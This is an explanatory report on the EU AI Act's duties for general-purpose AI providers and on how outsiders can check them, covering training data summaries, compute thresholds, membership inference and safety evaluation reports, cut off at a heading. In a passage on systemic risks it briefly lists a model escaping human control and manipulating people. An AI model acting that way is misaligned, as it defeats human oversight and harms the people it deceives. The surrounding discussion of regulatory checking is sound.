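# Checking safety and transparency obligations for general-purpose AI from outside

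## What providers owe and who may inspect it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models. These models, typically the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. Every provider must document its models and summarise their training data, and providers of the most capable models also have safety duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

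Such duties do little for people outside the company unless someone outside can check whether the provider met them. An official, a business that pays for access to the model, a researcher with a testing agreement, or a member of the public with a web browser might do this, but they see very different things.

### The duties of every provider

Article 53 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces as it stood in July 2026, gives providers four duties. Providers must write technical documentation of the model, keep it current, and include how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. Providers must also prepare separate information for downstream developers, the companies that build products on another provider's model. This information should help those developers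 understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own obligations under the Act. Annexes XI and XII set the minimum contents of both.

Article 53 also requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs. A 2019 directive lets rightsholders opt out by reserving their works against automated text and data mining. Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Of the four things Article 53 requires, the provider has to make only this summary public.

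Providers have fewer obligations for open-source models, meaning those released under a free licence with published weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and published information on their architecture and use. For these models, providers do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for downstream developers, but they still need the copyright policy and the training data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

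A company can also become a provider without selling the model itself. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a company that builds its own model into its own commercial chatbot as having placed the model on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

### The added duties for the most capable models

The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with effects serious or widespread enough to matter across the Union. It uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, and presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (floating point operations, or FLOP). The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, which is the first duty listed for these models in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI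 obligations under the AI Act*.

The independent experts who led the drafting of safety rules under the Act assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Their July 2025 statement, which opens the *Safety & Security Chapter* published by the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that runs an online edition of the Act), gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they meant. They also warned that the threshold was becoming outdated, as hundreds of models were estimated to cross it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it, add measures of capability, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

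Article 55 then adds four duties, in the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union, including their sources;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
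- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks officials mean. A model might escape human control, manipulate people in harmful ways, threaten their fundamental rights, or help someone carry out a cyberattack or cause a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological incident.

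Article 53 mostly requires documents, while Article 55 mostly requires conduct that meets standards such as "adequate" and "state of the art". A checker can compare a document with a list of required contents, but to judge whether a company's defences against theft are "adequate", the checker needs a view about what would have been enough.

### The Code of Practice

Both articles are short and don't specify how long a description should be or how much testing is enough before release. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns the duties into detailed commitments. A provider that signs it (a signatory) can point to the Code when the AI Office asks how it complies.

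Under Article 56 of the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 56*), the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of such codes. It may invite all model providers to take part, and civil society, academics and downstream developers may support the process. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the code was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, according to a Commission announcement reprinted by the Portuguese trade agency, Portugal Global, as *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Critics call the code self-regulation.

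The Code has three chapters, which different groups of experts wrote separately. The Transparency chapter covers the two documentation duties of Article 53. Its main tool is the Model Documentation Form, a template for the facts a provider must record about a model. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to writing a Safety and Security Framework that describes how they assess and manage systemic risk, and to checking at least once a year whether the Framework is still appropriate and whether they are following it. Before releasing a model, they also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office that justifies in detail why they consider the model's risks acceptable. Each signatory decides what counts as acceptable by defining tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do. The Code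 requires these tiers to be measurable but lets the signatory choose where to draw them. The signatory also explains why its tiers are appropriate, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the model passes.

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were on the first list of signatories. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, although the Model Documentation Form uses Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as its example of a model name.

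The Act still applies to providers that do not sign the Code. Article 53 requires a provider that does not rely on a code or a standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. xAI must do this for its transparency and copyright obligations, and Meta for all its obligations.

Signing the Code also gives a provider weaker protection than complying with a harmonised standard, which in EU product law is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authority must treat it as having met the duties the standard covers unless the authority can show otherwise. The Code carries no such presumption. Until a harmonised standard is available, a signatory may rely on the Code "to demonstrate compliance", but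 the AI Office can still find that evidence insufficient. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) states in its objectives that signatories recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act, which would give the code general validity across the Union. In July 2026 the European Union removed that option in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legislators' stated reason was that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking account of the opinion of the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives), and publishes its assessment. It has found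 the Code of Practice adequate, but this assessment covers the Code's text and not whether any particular signatory has kept to it.

### When the duties apply

Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office before it could request information, access to models or recalls. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

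For models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, the European Commission gives 2 August 2027 as the date from which the Act applies. Anyone checking for breaches therefore needs to establish a model's release date first. For example, the drafters of the Safety and Security chapter described o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as already on the EU market in July 2025, so the lack of a training data summary for one of these models in late 2026 would not be a violation.

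The 2026 amendments also postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as certain products for use in employment or policing, until December 2027 or August 2028. This has caused some confusion, but the postponement did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

### Who sees the evidence

Providers do not make public most of what they write under the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has three boxes beside each item to mark whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers, but no box for the public. Signatories promise only to publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream developers can request the documentation. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation itself.

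Even the AI Office receives information from the completed Form only on request. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may ask only for the items strictly necessary for its task at the time. But signatories give downstream developers the part intended for them without waiting for a request. Developers can also ask for more if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the signatory then normally has 14 days to answer.

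Downstream developers get little information about training, though. They get three of the Form's eight items on data: the type of data, the broad categories of source (web crawling, user data and so on), and a general description of how the provider processed it. Only authorities get to see how the provider obtained and selected the data and what methods it used to detect illegal content and bias. The AI Office also gets the model's number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while downstream developers get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

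Under the Form, only the AI Office receives the amount of training computation to two significant figures. National authorities get the order of magnitude, and downstream developers get no figure. Researchers and journalists therefore normally have to estimate the number that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, and with it all of Article 55, unless the provider has chosen to publish it.

External evaluators, qualified people who test a model but do not work for its provider, depend on the Code for their access. The Future of Life Institute's text of the safety chapter commits signatories to giving "an adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. They also get access to the version with the fewest safety measures and to the model's chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. A signatory need not provide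 this access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The signatory chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish. It promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. The limit on delays gives evaluators a way to publish what they learn from privileged access. People who receive the model's documentation have no comparable freedom, because confidentiality rules protect the trade secrets in it.

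The table lists what the Act and the Code entitle each group to see. Providers can show more. The rows on the Framework, the Model Report and evaluators' special access apply only to signatories of the safety chapter.

| Evidence | Public | Downstream developers | External evaluators | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Article 53 does not require publication | As the public | As the public | On request |
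| Documentation for building products (release dates, accepted inputs, intended uses, types of data source) | No | Yes, without asking | As the public | Most items, on request |
| Documentation of training (methods, reasons for design choices, exact size, computation, energy) | No | No | As the public | On request |
| Unredacted Safety and Security Framework | No | No | No | Yes, within five business days of the provider confirming it |
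| Full Model Report | No | No | No | Yes |
| Serious incident reports | No | No | No | Yes, without undue delay |
| Behaviour of the released model | Yes, by using it | Yes, by using it | Yes, plus chains of thought and the least restricted version | Yes, and it can demand further access |
| The training data itself | No | No | No | No standing access |

In the table, the AI Office can obtain nearly everything, and the public gets two useful things: a summary of the training data and the chance to use the model. Downstream developers get more than the public but less than the AI Office, and they can also report suspected breaches by the providers they depend on through a European Commission channel. People who work with a provider have a separate whistleblower tool, and they may know things the table doesn't cover.

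### Four questions for a checker

Compliance is too broad to check as a single question, so it helps to split it into four: did the provider do the required thing at all (existence), does it cover everything the rule requires (completeness), is it true (accuracy), and is it good enough (adequacy)?

Suppose a restaurant must keep a list of the allergens in its dishes. Any diner can confirm that the list exists by asking for it. EU food law names fourteen allergens, so a patient diner can also check that the list covers all of them for every dish. Checking its accuracy is harder. If the satay is listed as wheat-free, the diner must trust the list, see the label on the soy sauce, or send a portion to a laboratory. Even a complete and accurate list can fail to help a diner with an allergy, as when the restaurant writes "may contain nuts" beside every dish.

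The same questions apply to the kitchen, but a diner gets stuck sooner because customers never see the cleaning log. An inspector can read it and notice that nobody filled in Tuesday. To check the log's accuracy, such as whether somebody really scrubbed the fridge on a Wednesday marked with a tick, the inspector may need to take a swab or find a cook who will talk. Judging whether a weekly scrub is often enough requires knowledge of bacteria that no log contains.

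Transparency duties appear easier to check than safety duties. They produce documents whose contents are set by the Act and its templates, and one of these, the training data summary, is public. A reader can compare the headings in a provider's summary with the AI Office's template in an afternoon. To judge whether the same provider assessed its model's risks properly, the reader would need expertise and the unredacted Model Report, which they have no right to see.

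Once a provider releases a model, however, outsiders can test what it does. They can try to get it to help with something it should refuse, record what happens, and let others repeat the attempt. They cannot inspect the training data that the provider's summary describes, so a summary that omits a large source might look exactly like an honest one. The hypothesis may hold for checking whether a document exists and is complete but fail for checking whether it is accurate, or the answer may vary from duty to duty.

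## Checking model documentation and training data summaries

Most outsiders can't check a provider's model documentation because they don't have access to it. Anyone can read the training data summary, but almost nobody can see the data needed to verify it.

### The Model Documentation Form

A signatory can fill in the Code's Model Documentation Form or record the same facts in its own format. Some of these facts concern distribution, licences and intended uses, while the table covers those about how the provider built the model. It also gives the level of detail the European Commission specifies for each recipient. The word counts are recommendations.

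| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, 20 words | Same | Same |
| Design of the model and reasons for it | 100 words | Same | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | 300 words | Same | Nothing |
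| How the provider cleaned and processed data | 300 words | Same | Same |
| Training time | Days, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Training computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Same | Nothing |

Members of the public cannot check that this documentation exists, only that the signatory has published the contact details it promised. A downstream developer can see whether it receives its share. The AI Office can request the documentation, but if it asks a year after release, a provider that had written nothing could fill in the Form then. It would help to ask for the release-day version too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to keeping earlier versions for ten years after the model goes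 on the market. It also commits them to protecting the record from "unintended alterations", which doesn't cover deliberate backdating.

A reader who has the documentation can check that it is complete by looking for blank fields, but this doesn't show whether the answers are useful. The Form's example of an architecture description is "a transformer architecture", which fits nearly every large language model. Downstream developers can judge whether the documentation is adequate by trying to build something. A company that wants to draft hospital letters in Finnish needs to know whether the training data included Finnish and medical text. The item on languages and subject areas goes only to authorities, so the company has to look in the public training data summary or ask the provider for more information.

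Whether outsiders can check the documentation's accuracy depends on the item. Any customer can test the maximum input size by sending a longer input. If the provider publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters and inspect the architecture. The provider can also give the AI Office a secure hash of these weights, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. An official can use the hash to confirm that the weights under examination are the documented ones. Outsiders cannot count the parameters of a closed model, and even with open weights they can't tell how much data the provider used for training.

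### An entry that can switch the safety duties on or off

That gap matters most for training compute, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations and the provider works out the figure itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximation for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word):

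training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each training token. It uses about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 25 trillion tokens, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, and the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Training reaches the threshold at about 23.8 trillion tokens.

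The two models could look the same from outside. Open weights would show that both have 70 billion parameters, but not how many tokens they were trained on. In the public training data summary, the provider only has to tick one of three size bands for text, and both models fall in the top band, which starts at 10 trillion tokens. Whether the safety duties apply can therefore depend on an unchecked entry in a confidential document.

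Honest providers also have some leeway. The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, so a provider could report 8.1 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.05 × 10^25.

For the threshold, the Commission says the provider must also count computation that the formula doesn't cover if it contributed to the model's capabilities, including the generation of synthetic (machine-made) training data that isn't public. If the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for generating all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate.

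The rule on synthetic data could put even the 15-trillion-token model over the threshold. That model is 3.7 × 10^24 operations short. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a generator with a trillion parameters would make up the difference after writing 1.85 trillion tokens. If the provider keeps one token in ten, only 185 billion of them end up in the training set, a little over 1% of the total. Even an outsider who knew the model's parameter and token counts would then wrongly place it below the threshold.

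The AI Office has a better chance because it can compare entries on the Form with each other. The Commission's guidelines describe another way to estimate compute, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation (the share of peak speed they reached). One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 6.3 × 10^24 operations take about 147,000 chip-days and 1.05 × 10^25 take about 246,000. If a provider reports 15 trillion tokens and 246,000 chip-days, an official has good reason to ask why the two entries don't match.

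But the provider could answer that its chips reached only 30% utilisation, and the numbers would then match exactly. To settle this, the official would need evidence that the provider didn't write for the Form, such as logs from the training run or bills from a cloud company. The energy entry may not help, because a provider without a measurement may estimate energy from computation, and then the two entries agree automatically.

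Trade-secret protection keeps other people from making this comparison. A researcher who would notice an implausible chip count never sees it, and a downstream developer gets only a range for the model's size. The two can't pool what they know, because the developer has to keep the provider's trade secrets. Some of this secrecy is justified, since competitors could copy expensive decisions if they knew exactly how a provider chose and mixed its data. It is less clear what they would gain from a single figure for total training compute, which would be enough to show outsiders which side of the threshold the provider puts itself on. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, so the question will come up more often.

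### What companies choose to publish

Some companies publish much of this information anyway. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclosed. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's lead researchers, was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's Transparency chapter.

The researchers used 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computation), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what the company does about misuse. They contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, then settled the other 138 cases by discussion. Companies could respond to their scores and clarify or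 add disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The results page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists a final average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models, earning on average 27% of the available points in that area, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Mistral, earned no points in the category that covers a model's size and architecture.

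The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Some reversals were clear, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but not in 2025.

The index doesn't measure compliance with the AI Act. It covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before the duties applied, and a provider can meet the documentation duty without publishing any documentation. The scores also reward disclosure without testing whether it is true, so a company could earn the same point for publishing a false parameter count as for publishing the real one.

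Wan and colleagues also found that searching for disclosures is becoming easier. They had an AI agent search for public information on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports. For the average company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and it missed material they had found on 8. People still had to remove results that only looked relevant. Such an agent could help check whether a public document exists, but it added very little on data and computation, where companies disclose least.

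### What a training data summary contains

Providers do have to publish a summary of their training data. The AI Office published the template for this summary on 24 July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page document with three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the types and rough amounts of data, the languages and the date of the latest data. In the second, it describes its sources: public datasets, private datasets, web pages it crawled (collected automatically), data from its users, synthetic data, and anything else. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

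The level of detail depends on where the data came from. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider lists all the large public datasets it used. It can give less information about licensed data, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. If it used synthetic data from other AI models, it has to identify those models, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

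For web pages that the provider crawled itself, the template requires a list of the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider also names its crawlers, the programs that fetch the pages.

The provider must publish the summary on its website and on every public channel through which it distributes the model, no later than the day the model enters the EU market. If the provider continues training the model afterwards, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A company that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it used for the modification.

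Whether this information is enough depends on what the reader needs it for. The Commission expects the summary to help rightsholders judge how far a provider met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. The European Federation of Journalists, which had repeatedly called for more detailed requirements, criticised the template in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025). A journalist who wants to know whether a company used a particular article would rarely find out from even a perfect summary, because the template covers datasets and domains but not individual works.

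### Who has published a summary

Researchers have had to do a surprising amount of work just to check whether a summary exists, which should be the easiest task here. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models, all released after the duty to publish summaries began. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data.

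In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched more widely, using search engines and AI search tools and looking through model pages, legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries. They then turned to a European index of open-source models and found four. They also found a document in the repository of Microsoft's Phi-4 that followed a similar structure but was not presented as the required summary.

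They graded all five on six qualities, which they chose after reviewing research on the quality of technical documentation. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension made up a usefulness score. They broke the qualities down into 242 items, such as whether the provider gave its contact details or named the languages in the data. They scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted the scores by importance. They skipped items that didn't apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data lost no points for leaving those fields empty, and expressed the results as percentages.

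| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant information |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash (Poland) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Referred readers to other documents for its public data sources |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself, no version number |
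| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | A missing field on synthetic data, hard to export |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections, vague or irrelevant answers |

Microsoft answered a question about the public data it used by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The low score is still a little unfair as a measure of compliance. Microsoft hadn't presented the document as its legal summary, and because it released Phi-4 before August 2025, it had until August 2027 to publish one.

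The results show that small organisations could fill in the template well, which makes it harder for a large company to argue that the task is impractical. But they don't establish that the summaries were true, since some correctness items depend on whether the provider stated the amount of data accurately, and a reader can't tell that from the summary alone. The scoring can even favour a provider that discloses little. Bria stated that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details, and earned full marks for transparency in six of eight sections. It would have earned the same marks if it had also crawled the web and not disclosed it.

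The two researchers also didn't score the summaries independently. One scored each summary, the other then verified the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. In the Transparency Index, two people scored everything separately and disagreed 138 times. Blankvoort and colleagues also chose the weights themselves and hadn't yet tested them with rightsholders or the AI Office. Different weights probably wouldn't eliminate a gap as large as the one between Apertus and Phi-4, but they might change the order of the three models with a B+.

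Larger companies took longer to publish. In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still reported no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* later collected summaries for 11 models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the grading study, has continued to count public summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count as of 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. By early December the count had reached 80, with 46 models apparently missing a summary, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

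The group had graded 64 of the 80. Six earned an A or A+ for transparency, and all six came from European developers: Pleias, Aleph Alpha, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. The best transparency grade for any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic was C+, and Meta's models all got a C. For usefulness, every graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+.

The list of missing summaries includes four versions of IBM's Granite. IBM had the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index, so it apparently did not object in general to disclosing information about its data. A company that is very open about one model may still not publish the required summary for the next.

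The researchers call the list preliminary, and it may include models that don't currently need their own summary. One is Palmyra X5, Writer's flagship in May 2025. If Writer had placed it on the EU market by then, its summary isn't due until August 2027. Providers may also disagree about what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the group found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna, it may not need its own. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might label new models as updates to old ones to stay within the grace period.

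Even finding the documents is difficult. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, and the researchers found some others by accident. They have suggested that the AI Office host all the summaries in one place. A checker could then at least tell immediately that a summary was missing, rather than just hard to find.

### What the summaries leave out

Once readers have found a summary, they can check it against the template field by field. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and some, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers either. Anyone can see these failures, and no trade-secret rule prevents outsiders from pointing them out.

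Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a large, regularly updated public archive of web pages, but didn't say which versions they used. If they had, a publisher could check those versions to see which of its pages the provider had at least obtained.

Other answers were too vague to test. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which would be true whether or not it used the method for the model in question. Google described whole families of models in one document, so a rightsholder can't tell which data went into which model.

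The size bands have a similar weakness. Maynard notes that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and the small SmolLM3 all fall in the top band for text, above 10 trillion tokens. Providers can easily report the right band, but readers learn very little from it.

### Testing whether a summary is true

Maynard also points out that nobody audits the answers. The AI Act doesn't provide for a full audit of the data either. According to one of its recitals (explanatory passages with no binding force of their own), the AI Office should check whether providers have met their copyright and summary duties, without checking each work in the training data for copyright compliance. So people who suspect that a provider used their texts have to find much of the evidence themselves.

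Suppose a regional newspaper wants to know whether a provider trained a model on its articles. If the provider has published a proper list of domains and the newspaper isn't on it, that is only weak evidence that its articles weren't used. A provider that crawled 5 million domains had to list only 500,000 of them, and a newspaper with a few thousand short articles might easily fall below the cut-off.

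The provider could also have obtained the articles by a route that the list doesn't cover. Common Crawl may have copied them, in which case they belong under public datasets. A data broker may have sold them, other websites may have reposted them, or users may have pasted them into a chatbot. The newspaper could be missing from the list in any of these cases. Finding it on the list would be more informative, but still wouldn't prove that the provider kept a given article after filtering and trained on it.

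The newspaper can start with its own server logs. A web server normally records each page request, with the time, the internet address it came from and the name the visiting program sent. If the logs show thousands of visits from a provider's crawler in March, and the provider states in its summary that it did no crawling, the newspaper has found a contradiction worth reporting. It should compare the addresses with those the provider publishes for its crawler, because anyone can write a program that uses the same name.

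A newspaper's server logs show that a provider's crawler fetched its articles, but not what the provider did with them. The provider might have wanted them for a search engine, or to answer one user's question. If it got the articles from someone else's archive, the newspaper's logs won't show its crawler fetching them. Newspapers that delete their logs after a month may have nothing left to check when the training data summary comes out.

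The newspaper can prepare for future models by planting marker texts, also known as canaries. It writes a set of random, meaningless sentences, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the rest private for comparison. After the provider releases a new model, the newspaper measures how predictable each sentence is to the model. Because the choice was random, the published sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most predictable of 1,000 sentences if the model had not been trained on it.

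The newspaper can also put different markers on its public pages and behind its paywall to learn something about how its text reached the model. But a model may retain no measurable trace of a sentence that appeared once in its training data, and a provider's filters may remove strange or repeated text before training. Finding no trace of a marker is therefore weak evidence that the provider didn't use the site. Markers also don't help with articles the newspaper published years ago without them.

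An outside tester can try membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training set. Language models assign probabilities to the next token, and they tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data than to similar text that is new to them. The tester uses these probabilities to calculate a score for each document and flags documents that score above a cut-off. This is easiest with open weights, since many companies don't give customers the full probabilities.

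Some documents will score highly by chance. Suppose the newspaper tests 1,000 articles with a method that wrongly flags 1% of texts that weren't in the training set. If the provider used none of the articles, the method would flag about 10 on average, and the chance of it flagging at least 25 would be about 1 in 24,000, assuming the articles are independent. Finding 25 hits would therefore be strong evidence that the provider trained on some of them.

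However, the 1% rate has to hold for the newspaper's own articles. Suppose the newspaper measured it on blog posts, and its articles use more stock phrases and familiar names. If the real rate for its articles is 2.5%, it should expect 25 hits even from a model that never saw them. Unpublished articles the newspaper wrote in the same period would be a much better comparison, if it has enough of them. Articles from after the model's training wouldn't solve the problem, because new names and events make them less predictable than the older ones.

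The articles also have to be independent. If the 1,000 articles were really 100 stories, each in ten nearly identical local editions, the test would flag either all ten versions of a story or none. Three wrongly flagged stories would then produce 30 false hits, and the chance of getting 25 or more would rise from 1 in 24,000 to about 8%. The newspaper could avoid this by testing one version of each story, but it would then have only 100 documents to test.

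Even when the test is sound, the newspaper can't tell which of the 25 hits are articles the provider used, because about 10 of them are probably false. The result also doesn't show that the summary is wrong, since the articles may have come from a public dataset that the provider listed.

Ten hits wouldn't clear the provider either. If the method catches only 2% of the texts that were in the training set, and the provider used 100 of the newspaper's articles, the expected number of hits is 11.

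## Checking safety evaluations

Outsiders can't see a provider's training data, but they can usually buy access to its model and try to repeat its safety tests. Suppose a provider says it tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon and found the risk acceptable. An outsider can read the published evidence, run the test again, or look for an independent evaluator who had better access than customers get. These checks can catch a bad claim much more easily than they can confirm a good one.

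### What the provider has to test and report

The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. They can use question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming (adversarial testing) or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art methods, and the Code adds that results must be accurate for the test itself, give some indication of the model's behaviour outside it, and be reproducible.

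A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester wrote a poor prompt, stopped it too early or gave it no tools. Getting a model to show everything it can do is called elicitation. Signatories must do this at least as well as anyone likely to misuse the model could, and they must test the model with the kind of tools they expect it to have in real products. For example, if a provider's own scenario involves a criminal group that could fine-tune the model (train it further) on virology papers, asking the model a few questions in a chat window isn't enough.

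In the Model Report, the provider must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must describe how it ran and scored the tests, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human ones. The provider should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can submit the report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay.

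Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Transcripts can reveal problems that don't show up in a score, such as a software bug or a model that refused to answer. But if a bug spoiled 20% of the runs, five random samples would all miss it about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). With 30 samples, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a release depends on a surprisingly low score. It still has to trust that the provider drew the samples at random.

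The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary only has to describe the results and the measures taken at a high level. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this rule for significantly reducing public scrutiny.

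Many large providers publish long accounts of their tests anyway, called system cards or model cards, and these are what outsiders read. A provider that leaves something out of its system card may still have told the AI Office about it in the Model Report, which is a separate document.

### Reading the published results

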